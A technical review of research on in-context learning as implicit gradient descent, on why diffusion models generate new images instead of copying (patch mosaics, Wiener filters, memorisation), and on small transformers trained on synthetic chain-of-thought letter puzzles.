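A successor of that method divided about 28 million of a language model's roughly 67 million weights into 38,912 components. For each input, the method marks many components as unimportant, so removing any combination of these should do no harm. The researchers searched for harmful combinations and, after 320 steps of optimisation, found some whose removal drastically changed the model's output.

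## Linear regression in context and the gradient descent hypothesis

Researchers know the circuit inside a compiled transformer because they wrote it. With in-context learning, the model can already do the task, and researchers want to know how. After the lines "maison → house" and "chat → cat", a language model can complete "chien →" with "dog" without any change to its weights. According to the gradient descent hypothesis, the model does this by running gradient descent internally on the examples in its input. Linear regression became the standard test case because its best possible predictor has a closed form.

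### A regression problem in the prompt

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on sequences x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. Each x is a list of 20 random numbers, and y = w·x for a hidden weight vector w. Every sequence has a new w, so the model can predict the next y only by using the earlier pairs. The transformer had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, and it trained on 32 million of these sequences and no text.

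Least squares is the best predictor here. It chooses the w that fits the examples, or the one with the smallest norm if several do. With 20 examples it recovers the true w exactly. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

Memorisation cannot explain this result. Garg and colleagues estimated that the best of the 32 million weight vectors seen in training would give an error of about 0.2. For a model trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, the best would give an error of about 0.5, yet that model performed about as well as the original.

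The transformer therefore has some general method for regression, at least on data like its training data. We cannot tell which method it uses from its low error, because every method that converges to the least squares solution eventually makes the same predictions.

### One gradient step in one layer

For N examples, half the mean squared error is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

At w = 0 the gradient is −(1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η moves w to (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x_q is then

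(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_q).

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x, and the new input 3, the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. With step size η, the prediction is therefore 15η, which equals the true value of 6 at η = 0.4. The same step size fails on other prompts. With the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), and the same rule and new input, the prediction is 30η, or 12 at η = 0.4, twice the correct answer.

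An attention layer can compute this sum. It gives each earlier token a key and a value, gives the current token a query, and adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. Suppose each earlier token holds a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the layer uses xᵢ as the key, yᵢ as the value and x_q as the query. If the weight is simply the product xᵢ · x_q, the layer's output, scaled by η/N, equals the prediction after one gradient step.

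Researchers call this simplified layer linear attention. Standard attention passes the products through a softmax, so in the first example the output would be a weighted average of 2 and 4, about 3.9, unless another part of the network rescaled it.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues published this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) and tested whether training produces it. They trained one linear attention layer on problems with 10 inputs and 10 examples, and compared it with a single gradient step of tuned size. The two had the same loss. After a simple correction for scale, the trained weights approximately matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. The layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training, where a fixed step size is too large.

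Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, explained the match. They proved that for random Gaussian inputs and noisy outputs, the best single layer of linear attention performs one gradient step. The ideal predictor is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), but this requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs. One such layer cannot do that, and a gradient step is the closest it can get. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer also rescales those directions. If the outputs come from a random neural network instead of a linear rule, the best layer still takes one gradient step for linear regression. Mahankali and colleagues report that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett independently proved that training by gradient flow reaches this optimum.

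The best single layer still predicts poorly. When the noise is negligible, Mahankali and colleagues' formula gives a step size of N/(N + d + 1) for N examples with d inputs each, which leaves an average error of (d + 1)/(N + d + 1) on Garg and colleagues' scale. For 20 inputs and 40 examples, the error is 0.34, compared with 0.0006 for the 12-layer transformer.

### What deeper models compute

Von Oswald and colleagues found that linear attention models with two and five layers did better than they would have by performing one plain gradient descent step per layer. The models' predictions matched those of GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also multiplies the inputs by I − γXXᵀ at each step, where I is the identity matrix and the columns of X are the example inputs.

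This transformation makes the curvature more even. If XXᵀ has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and γ is 0.1, the eigenvalues become 1.44 and 0.81. Their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8, so gradient descent converges faster.

The evidence for the five-layer model is weaker than for the single layer. Von Oswald and colleagues had to tune a separate η and γ for each layer, and averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the loss, unlike in the single-layer case. Models with a softmax also approximated gradient descent, but less closely. When x and y were separate tokens, as they would be in text, a two-layer model seemed to use its first layer to join each pair and its second to take one gradient step.

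In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied standard transformers in Garg and colleagues' setting. They fitted a new readout to each layer to measure how good its prediction was, then compared the sequence of predictions with the steps of known algorithms. The predictions most closely matched an iterative form of Newton's method, with each middle layer advancing by about three iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps.

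Newton's method is called second-order because it uses curvature as well as the gradient. Here it approximates the inverse of the matrix S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ by repeating

M ← 2M − MSM,

and predicts with w = M Σ yᵢxᵢ. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), S is 5 and Σ yᵢxᵢ is 10. Starting from M = 0.1, the predictions for the input 3 are 3, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98. Each iteration squares the relative error, which goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. Gradient descent multiplies the error by a fixed factor instead. If that factor were a half, the error after three steps would be 1/16.

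Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on inputs that varied far more in some directions than in others. Such inputs greatly slow gradient descent, but they hardly affected the transformers or Newton's method. They also proved that a transformer can perform k Newton iterations with k layers plus a fixed number of extra layers.

Similar predictions do not prove that the layers carry out Newton's update. Fu and colleagues mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton's method and converges as fast. The results rule out that these transformers take one plain gradient step per layer, but they could still be using some other gradient-based method.

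### Failure outside the training range

Garg and colleagues found that their transformer performed well under several kinds of distribution shift, such as noisy outputs or a new input from a different region than the examples. In most of these tests, however, they kept the inputs at the same overall scale as in training.

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 small transformers on functions of one variable, f(x) = ax + b. One 12-layer model, trained with a and b drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, had a squared error close to zero on new functions from that distribution. When they drew a and b from a distribution ten times as wide, the error rose to 73.5. On these functions, averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples gave an error of 4.0, and always predicting zero gave 199. Least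 squares would have made no error, because two points determine a line.

The models also had limits on their output, which Naim and colleagues call boundary values. For a model trained with a, b and x between −5 and 5, the largest possible training output is 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. On the function 9x, the model's predictions were roughly right up to 30 and then stayed near 30 as x increased. At much larger x, they became erratic. Training on a wider range raised the limit but made predictions less accurate for small values.

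Naim and colleagues conclude that the models do not perform linear regression. A ceiling on the predictions is inconsistent with an exact gradient step, exact least squares or exact Newton's method, because multiplying the outputs in the prompt by ten would multiply each method's prediction by ten. But a model could approximate one of these methods within its training range and fail beyond it. Transformers usually rescale their activations to a roughly fixed length before the final readout, which limits the output whatever the earlier layers compute. This rescaling would not explain why the limit is so close to the largest training value.

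Naim and colleagues expect larger models to have similar limits on other tasks, but they did not test any. (The section on small transformers covers claims about reasoning that rest on the same kind of extrapolation.)

### From regression to LLaMA-7B

The gradient descent hypothesis combines three claims: that suitable weights would make a transformer run gradient descent, that training on regression problems produces such weights, and that language models trained on text learn from examples in a prompt in the same way. The construction proves that suitable weights exist. There is strong evidence that training finds them for a single layer of linear attention, but deeper models seem to use a faster method. These results don't directly test the third claim, because none of them involves a language model.

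Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested the claim about language models. They first objected to the assumptions behind the regression results. The transformers in those experiments learned only from solved examples from one family of tasks, whereas language models learn to predict ordinary text. The scaling factor η/N also requires the layer to adjust to the number of examples, but the construction does not specify how it would.

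Another objection is that the construction's weights don't resemble those of real models. In a language model the size of LLaMA-7B (7 billion parameters), the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates, however, which weakens this objection. If a model stored x and y along rotated directions, it could do the same calculation using matrices with hardly any zeros.

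Shen and colleagues then tested whether the order of the examples matters. Full-batch gradient descent gives the same result in any order, and so does the sum in the construction. They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more across these orders than when they fine-tuned the model on the examples with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, for which order can matter. This variation rules out an exact equivalence between in-context learning and any method that ignores order.

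They directly compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on four text classification datasets, either putting one to eight examples in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on them for 200 epochs. Since a hidden regression model might occupy only part of the network, they also tried fine-tuning a single value matrix, in a middle or a deep layer. They compared accuracy, the overlap between the ten most probable next tokens, and how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens were.

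In-context learning and fine-tuning differed on all three measures. Reordering the examples in a prompt changed the model's outputs less than switching from in-context learning to fine-tuning did. On the news task, fine-tuning reached only 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

These differences do not settle the question. Most pairs of fine-tuned models with different learning rates or training lengths also had little overlap with each other, so in-context learning could overlap little with some of them and still match another. Fine-tuning a value matrix for 200 epochs is very different from taking a few gradient steps on a small regression model encoded in the activations. Shen and colleagues could not test every part of the network that might contain such a model, and they left the equivalence open. They also acknowledged that the version of the hypothesis they tested, which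 covers all pretrained transformers and all well-defined tasks, may be too strong.

### The hypothesis since 2025

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly narrowed the hypothesis to simplified transformers and regression tasks. A broader version has returned as a mathematical identity, and another mechanism has more direct support for language models. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (May 2026) still describes the idea that each layer performs one gradient step as debated.

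The other mechanism relies on function vectors, which are patterns of activations that encode a task, such as translating a word into English. Adding a function vector to a model's activations can make the model do the task without examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, looked for the attention heads that carry these vectors in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts. If this made the right answer more probable, the head carried information about the task.

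They then disabled heads by fixing their outputs at an average value. Disabling function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples. They also tested induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as the main function vector heads stayed intact. In the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds mattered about equally, so a study of that model alone would have missed the difference.

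These experiments show which heads matter but not how those heads compute the vector from the examples, so gradient descent could still play some part. However, the experiments intervene on language models trained on ordinary text, and little of the evidence for gradient descent comes from interventions of this kind.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, revived the idea that a prompt acts like a change in the weights. An attention layer passes its output to a layer with a weight matrix W. Suppose that this output is a without the examples and a + δ with them. The next layer gives the same result if the examples are absent and W changes by

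ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖².

For example, if W = 2, a = 3 and δ = 1, the result with the examples is 2 × (3 + 1) = 8. Without them, raising W to 2⅔ gives the same result, 2⅔ × 3 = 8.

This holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it does not show that the model has learned anything from the examples. Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time gives a sequence of weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as gradient descent. They acknowledge that any sequence of changes can be written this way with a suitable loss, which need not measure errors on the task. The weight change also differs for each new input, unlike the change made by fine-tuning.

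Their stronger evidence comes from a transformer trained on linear regression, where these implied changes pointed in much the same direction as the gradients from fine-tuning. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

Comparisons between the behaviour of language models and gradient descent give mixed results. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, gave the same examples to three language models and two simple classifiers. One classifier was logistic regression, which they used to represent gradient descent, and the other took a vote among the nearest examples. With ten examples each, all five scored 88–89% on a news dataset, but on a sentiment dataset the classifiers scored 72–73% and the language models 90–93%. The language models resembled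 the classifiers when the examples were relevant to the question, and otherwise probably relied on what they had learned in training. Their answers agreed slightly more often with the nearest-example vote than with logistic regression.

Agreement between answers is weak evidence about the internal process, and logistic regression is only one of the methods that use gradients. Narnoli and Surdeanu also cite a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues that supports the gradient descent hypothesis. It found that rare examples influence language models more than common ones, as they would if the models learned from their prediction errors.

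*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods using artificial languages with exact grammars. Models of different sizes and families reached similar proficiency after fine-tuning, but their proficiency varied widely when they learned from examples in the prompt. Repeating examples made performance worse in the prompt but not in fine-tuning.

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (October 2026) describes an experiment in which models take real gradient steps while reading a document. It reports that these steps lowered the loss of models with softmax attention by 5–20%, and that the adapted models did better than attention over the full text. Hybrid models, which include linear attention, improved by less than 1%. The paper's explanation is that hybrids already adapt through the running summary they keep of the text. This fits the mathematics,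 since linear attention, unlike softmax attention, can perform a gradient step exactly. The softmax models' improvement also suggests that they do not get everything from their context that gradient descent could provide. But the experiment measured how well models predict a document, so it is only indirect evidence about how they learn a task from a few examples.

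## Diffusion models whose best possible solution only copies

In the regression experiments, the best possible predictor is also the one people want, so researchers can judge a transformer by how closely it matches that predictor. The training loss for diffusion models, which many image generators use, also has a best possible solution in closed form, but a model that reached it would only reproduce its training images. Trained diffusion models usually generate new images, so the novelty must come from how they deviate from that solution. Researchers disagree about what causes the deviation.

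### Generating by removing noise

Training takes a clean image x, written as a list of d numbers, and adds random noise to it:

z = x + σε.

Here ε is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the noise level. A network called the denoiser takes z and σ and outputs D(z, σ), an estimate of x. The loss is the average squared error over the training images, the random noise and a range of noise levels.

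To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise at a high σ and lowers σ to zero in steps. A step from σ to a smaller value σ′ replaces z by

z′ = D(z, σ) + (σ′/σ)(z − D(z, σ)).

Halving the noise level moves the image halfway towards the denoiser's estimate. All the randomness is in the starting noise, so researchers can give two denoisers the same starting noise and compare their results image by image. Some versions also shrink the image as they add noise, but they work on the same principle.

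### The best possible denoiser

The squared error is lowest when D is the average of all the clean images that could have produced z, weighted by their probability. During training, the only candidates are the training images x₁ to x_N. Noise turns xᵢ into z with a probability density proportional to exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/2σ²), so the best possible denoiser is

D(z, σ) = Σ wᵢxᵢ,  with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/2σ²),

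where the weights add up to 1. It is an average of the training images in which those closest to z count most.

Suppose that the training set contains only the numbers −1 and +1. The weight on +1 is then e^(2z/σ²) times the weight on −1, and the average simplifies to

D(z, σ) = tanh(z/σ²).

For σ = 0.5 and z = 0.3, the weights are 0.92 and 0.08, and the estimate is 0.83. Halving σ to 0.25 moves z to 0.57. The new estimate is tanh(9.07), which is within a ten-millionth of 1. A last step to σ = 0 moves z to that estimate. Smaller steps end at the same point. As σ approaches zero, z/σ² grows without limit, so every positive z ends at +1 and every negative z at −1.

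The same happens with images, because the nearest training image takes all the weight as σ approaches zero. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) describe a feedback loop in which a training image gains weight as z gets closer to it, and so pulls z towards itself more strongly.

A worse denoiser can produce something new. The best linear denoiser for the same two numbers is z/(1 + σ²). Its average squared error at σ = 0.5 is 0.2, compared with about 0.07 for the tanh denoiser. At σ = 0.5 and z = 0.3 it gives 0.24, and following it from there in small steps to σ = 0 leads to 0.27, which is not in the training set. Whether 0.27 is a good output depends on where the training numbers came from, which does not affect the training loss. If they record coin flips, 0.27 is a mistake, but if they are two draws from a normal distribution, it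 is a plausible new value.

Trained networks produce images much closer to one another's than to the optimal denoiser's. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, compared outputs from 1,000 shared starting points on CIFAR-10 using r², which is 1 for a perfect match and negative when a prediction is worse than a constant guess. The optimal denoiser predicted a trained network's images with an r² of −0.14, while a second network with a different architecture scored 0.93. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) trained two models on non-overlapping sets of faces and started both from the same noise. Niedoba and colleagues cite it as evidence that such models produce nearly identical images.

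### A denoiser limited to patches

Kamb and Ganguli trace the novelty to two properties of convolutional networks, locality and equivariance. Locality means that the network computes each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood of the input. Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output, because the network applies the same weights at every position. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions, and it too has a closed form.

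The derivation follows the same steps as before. If the output at a pixel can depend only on the P × P patch around it, the squared error is lowest when the output is the average of the clean values that pixel could have had, given the patch. If the rule must also be the same at every position, the candidates are all the patches in all the training images. The estimate for the pixel at position p is therefore

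D(z, σ)ₚ = Σ w_q c_q,  with w_q proportional to exp(−‖zₚ − q‖²/2σ²),

where q runs over the training patches, c_q is the central pixel of q, and zₚ is the patch of z around p.

With equivariance alone, the denoiser could generate only shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, distant parts of an image can come from different training images, but each part stays in its original position. Under both restrictions, any training patch can appear anywhere in the image. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the denoising process converges, every pixel of the finished image equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches that pixel's surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

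The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and uses patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Every generated pixel ends up black or white and must match the majority colour of its patch. A white stripe two pixels wide on a black background meets this condition, but a lone white pixel does not. On a 32 × 32 image that wraps round at the edges, about 4.9 million patterns of vertical stripes alone meet it, whereas the optimal denoiser can generate only the two training images.

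To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained convolutional networks of two types, ResNets and U-Nets, on small images and gave the networks and the formulas the same starting noise. Most such networks pad the border of an image with zeros, which reveals the position of nearby pixels, so the version with patches from any position matches border patches only with border patches. The table gives the median r² from Kamb and Ganguli's conference poster:

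| Trained network | Patches from any position | Patches from the same position | Optimal denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, U-Net | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces), ResNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| CelebA (faces), U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The paper's abstract also gives 0.95 for CIFAR-10, although its main text gives 0.90 for the ResNet.

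The U-Net trained on faces fits the same-position formula better. Eyes and mouths appear in similar places throughout CelebA, so position is informative. The U-Net can infer a pixel's position because its outputs can depend on the whole 32 × 32 image, while the ResNet's depend on at most 17 × 17 pixels.

The theory has one fitted hyperparameter, the patch size P, but P takes a different value at each noise level. Kamb and Ganguli chose these values to match the trained network. The best patch size is large at high noise and shrinks to less than about five pixels towards the end of generation.

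Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs, a familiar kind of error, and the formula often produced the same mistake from the same noise. The patches used late in the process are too small to contain all the legs, so nothing ensures that the number of legs is correct.

Attention layers violate the theory's main assumption because they let distant parts of an image influence each other directly. The formula still predicted the outputs of a U-Net with attention better than the optimal denoiser did, with a median r² of 0.77 on 100 images. Most commonly, the network's output resembled the formula's mosaic but contained a coherent object on a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli leave a theory of attention to future work. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) approaches larger structures through data generated by simple grammars, in which small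 features combine into larger ones. It also studies how diffusion models assemble new data from the features they have learned.

*Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory* (Neogi and Iqbal, 2026) builds on the patch theory. It uses locality and equivariance to predict how statistical dependence between distant pixels grows during generation. The prediction held for a toy grid and for MNIST digits.

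### Locality that comes from the images

U-Nets and transformers can both produce outputs that depend on the whole image, but they respond mostly to nearby pixels when the noise is low. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that networks learn this locality from the correlations between pixels, and that convolution is not the cause.

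The best linear denoiser, the Wiener filter, shows how correlations can produce locality. For data with a mean of zero, it splits z along the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix and multiplies each component by v/(v + σ²), where v is the data's variance in that direction. Components with v much larger than σ² stay almost unchanged, and the others shrink towards zero.

Take two neighbouring pixels, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The variance is 1.9 in the direction in which both pixels change together and 0.1 in the direction in which they differ. The filter's estimate of the first pixel is then

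0.37z₁ + 0.28z₂ at σ = 1,  and  0.95z₁ + 0.04z₂ at σ = 0.1.

At high noise, the filter gives the neighbouring pixel about three quarters as much weight as the pixel itself, and at low noise it gives the neighbour almost none. The useful neighbourhood therefore shrinks as the noise falls, as Kamb and Ganguli's fitted patches do, even though the filter has no convolutional layers. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour would have no weight at any noise level.

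Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly each output pixel of a trained network responds to each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar response patterns, and both patterns resembled the Wiener filter's. On centred faces, the pattern depended on the output pixel's position and was no longer a simple patch.

Lukoianov and colleagues also changed the data while keeping the architecture the same. They added a letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, always in the same place but in a random colour, so that the pixels along the W were correlated. A U-Net trained from scratch on these images learned to respond in a W-shaped pattern, even at low noise levels. This shows that the data can determine which pixels matter in a network that can see the whole image. Architecture can still limit which pixels a network can use. In a single step, a ResNet with a 17 × 17 field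 cannot respond to a pixel 20 places away, whatever the data. In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues make the moderate claim that architecture influences image quality, but that its primary role is to capture the locality already present in the data.

### Why a good prediction leaves the cause open

Lukoianov and colleagues built their own predictor by replacing the fitted square patches with shapes computed from the Wiener filter, which do not require measurements of a trained network. The table compares it with others on CIFAR-10. The figures are r² values for the match with a trained U-Net in the first two columns and with a network called NCSN++ in the third:

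| Predictor | Kamb and Ganguli (median) | Lukoianov and colleagues (mean) | Niedoba and colleagues (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal denoiser | 0.41 | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's patches | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Wiener filter | not tested | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Patches from the Wiener filter | not tested | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| A second trained network | not tested | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The patch theory's score ranges from 0.30 to 0.90 across studies of the same dataset. The studies used different networks, implementations and averages, any of which could explain part of the range. The high scores in Kamb and Ganguli's paper therefore apply to their convolution-only networks and their procedure for fitting P, and may not hold for diffusion models in general.

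The Wiener filter did better than the patch theory in both later comparisons, although it cannot make a mosaic because every image it generates is a linear function of the starting noise. On a dataset of animal faces, its r² of 0.68 was higher than that of any patch method Niedoba and colleagues tried. Predictors that work differently can have similar r² values because most of the variance in small photographs lies in broad areas of light and colour. A predictor that gets these right will have a high r² even if it gets the detail wrong. The filter's images looked oversaturated, while the patch methods' images had fine-grained artefacts and were not always coherent as a whole.

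Because P is fitted to the network, r² also cannot show why the network is local. A network that is local because of its architecture and one that is local because of its training images could lead to the same fitted patch sizes, and so to the same r². A high r² still supports the claim that the network's output is close to a local average of training patches.

Fitting a formula more closely to a trained network can improve its predictions without helping to explain the network. Niedoba and colleagues started from a patch method with an r² of 0.67 on CIFAR-10. They raised this to 0.73 by using gradient descent to adjust how much each pixel counts, so that the method would match a trained network, and then to 0.76 by adding images generated by that network to the collection of patches. This is the best score among the formulas they compared, but it depends partly on the network itself and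 is still well below the 0.93 of a second network.

The evidence for equivariance is weaker than the evidence for locality. Lukoianov and colleagues' predictor did not improve when it could use patches from other positions. Niedoba and colleagues found that adding shifted training images helped at low noise but not consistently at higher noise. Networks with attention are not equivariant, yet they generate images much like those of other networks.

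### Where trained models copy

These formulas all describe how a network generates new images. Networks also sometimes copy their training images, which can breach privacy or copyright, so a complete explanation has to cover copying as well.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, argue that a model departs from the optimal denoiser only in regions where it was not trained. When noise with standard deviation σ is added to a high-dimensional image, almost all the noisy versions lie at nearly the same distance from the original. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, that distance is about 55σ, give or take about 0.7σ. The training inputs therefore form thin shells around the training images, and at most noise levels the shells do not overlap. For an input in one of these shells, the optimal denoiser returns the training image at the shell's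 centre.

Song and colleagues found that generation soon leaves these shells in a large transformer trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. They compared four sizes of this transformer with the optimal denoiser. Larger models were closer to it inside the shells and further from it outside. When they added noise to a training image and used the largest model to remove it, they got the same image back unless the noise level was in the highest fifth of the schedule. They also report that enlarging the region covered by training makes a model generalise worse.

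These results count against the view that a diffusion model fits its target poorly everywhere. But they are compatible with the idea that it averages over patches, because a patch from a slightly noisy training image usually resembles the original patch more than any other. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) found that at low noise, averages over fairly small patches match the optimal denoiser exactly. Selective underfitting describes where the network departs from the optimal denoiser. Some other property of the network, possibly local averaging, has to determine what it outputs there.

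### Model size and training time

Another explanation is that a model generates new images when it is too small to store its training set. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, studied this with artificial data from a mixture of normal distributions, so they knew the true source. They compared the training losses of two denoisers, one that is optimal for the true source and generalises, and one that copies as many training examples as a model of a given size can store. They hypothesise that a trained model of that size copies if the copying denoiser has the lower training loss, and otherwise generalises.

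A rough calculation shows how much of the training set a denoiser must store before copying gives a lower average error than generalising. Suppose the data form well-separated clusters in many dimensions, and σ equals the spread of a cluster. A denoiser that generalises then has a squared error of half the cluster's variance. One that copies has almost no error on the examples it has stored. For the others, it returns a different example from the same cluster, which gives an error of twice the variance. If it stores a fraction f of the training set, its average error is about 2(1 − f) times the variance, which is lower than the generalising denoiser's error when f exceeds 3/4.

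Buchanan and colleagues did the full calculation over all noise levels and used it to predict the model size at which networks switch to copying their training data. Networks trained by gradient descent switched close to the predicted size. This is stronger evidence than a fitted r², because they made the prediction before the test and knew the true source of the data. But the networks had a special form that matches the artificial data, so the formula does not directly give the size at which an ordinary image model would switch.

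Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) emphasise training time instead. In their account, a model learns to generate good new images well before it starts to copy, so training that stops in between avoids copying. (In modular addition, memorisation came first and generalisation later.)

Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, derived such a sequence exactly for very wide networks that behave as if they were linear in their weights. Training passes through three phases:

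1. The network learns a nearly linear denoiser, which works on new data.
2. The training loss falls to zero because the denoiser develops narrow bumps around the noisy training examples. Elsewhere it treats its input as pure noise, so it does badly on new data but does not generate copies.
3. The network reaches the optimal denoiser and copies.

A training loss near zero is therefore not enough to show that a model copies. But the theory leaves out much of what needs explaining, because before the last phase these networks generate only samples from a normal distribution, with none of the edges or objects of an image.

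The explanations can all be partly true, and the best way to separate them is with experiments that change one factor at a time. Adding W changed the network's locality without changing its architecture, so convolution cannot be the only source of locality. Buchanan and colleagues' networks switched to copying as their size changed, which the patch formula cannot predict because it does not include model size. Training a ResNet with a small receptive field on just the all-black and all-white images would test whether size and training time alone determine copying. The patch theory predicts that the network would keep generating mosaics however large it was and however long it trained. If only size and training time mattered, it would eventually generate only plain black and plain white images.

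## Small transformers on synthetic tasks: a disputed conclusion and one tested at scale

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The steps often help with problems that take several operations, and developers now build "reasoning models" that write long chains of them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), based on experiments with very small transformers, that this ability is a "brittle mirage" that fails once a problem differs from the training data. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu also used small transformers to draw conclusions about language models' architecture, and then tested them in 64 much larger training runs.

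### Letter puzzles with written steps

Zhao and colleagues built an environment called DataAlchemy, in which every problem is a short string of letters followed by instructions. The instruction F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL, F1 and F2, the model should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN, both of which a program can check.

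The models learned only from these puzzles, so nothing in the test could have leaked in from other text. The default model had four layers, 32 numbers per token and about 68,000 weights. On the combinations of instructions in its training data, it got every step and every answer right. On other combinations it almost never got both right:

| Training combinations | Test combination | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
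|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the model carries out the first instruction correctly and then makes a mistake. For example, a model trained only on F1 F2 was given HUSP, F1 and F1. It wrote the correct intermediate string, UHFC, but replaced the remaining F1 with F2. It then applied F2 correctly and answered HFCU.

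The few correct answers in these rows are probably coincidences. A model that applies F1 where the puzzle requires F2, or the reverse, is right only if both have the same effect on the intermediate string, as they do on ANAN. This is true of only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the 0.01% in the table.

In the last two rows, the answers are right because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. The model wrote the steps for the order in its training data, so its reasoning did not match the question. When Zhao and colleagues replaced F1 with string reversal, for which the order matters, the steps and the answers were all wrong.

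Changing the length had a similar effect. After training on four-letter strings, the models solved no puzzles with two, three, five or six letters. For the five-letter string IGLLQ, one model gave the four-letter answer TYYV instead of TYYDV. Models trained on puzzles with a fixed number of instructions failed when that number changed.

Zhao and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. Accuracy fell as they changed more tokens, and insertions usually reduced it most. Some of these changes alter the puzzle itself. For example, deleting one of two instructions leaves a one-step problem of a kind that was not in the training data.

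### What the training data leave open

These results show that the models did not learn to follow instructions in general, but little in the training data required it. In the second row of the table, F2 follows F1 whenever F1 comes first, so a model that ignores the second instruction in those cases makes no training errors. The two-weight model at the start of this report had the same problem, because x₁ and x₂ were always equal in its data. Likewise, if every training string has four letters, "write four letters" fits the data as well as "write as many letters as the question has".

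Two further findings are consistent with this explanation. Fine-tuning on a tiny share of data (about 0.015%) with the new combination was enough for the model to handle it. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly enlarges the range of familiar problems. But the model may already have been able to do both operations and needed only a few examples to identify which rule was meant. The model also performed better on new lengths when the training text came in segments of varying length.

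A stricter test would use more operations. Ten operations make 100 ordered pairs, and training on 99 of them would cover every operation in both positions, with at least nine partners in each. If the model still failed on the missing pair, a lack of variety would be a much less likely explanation.

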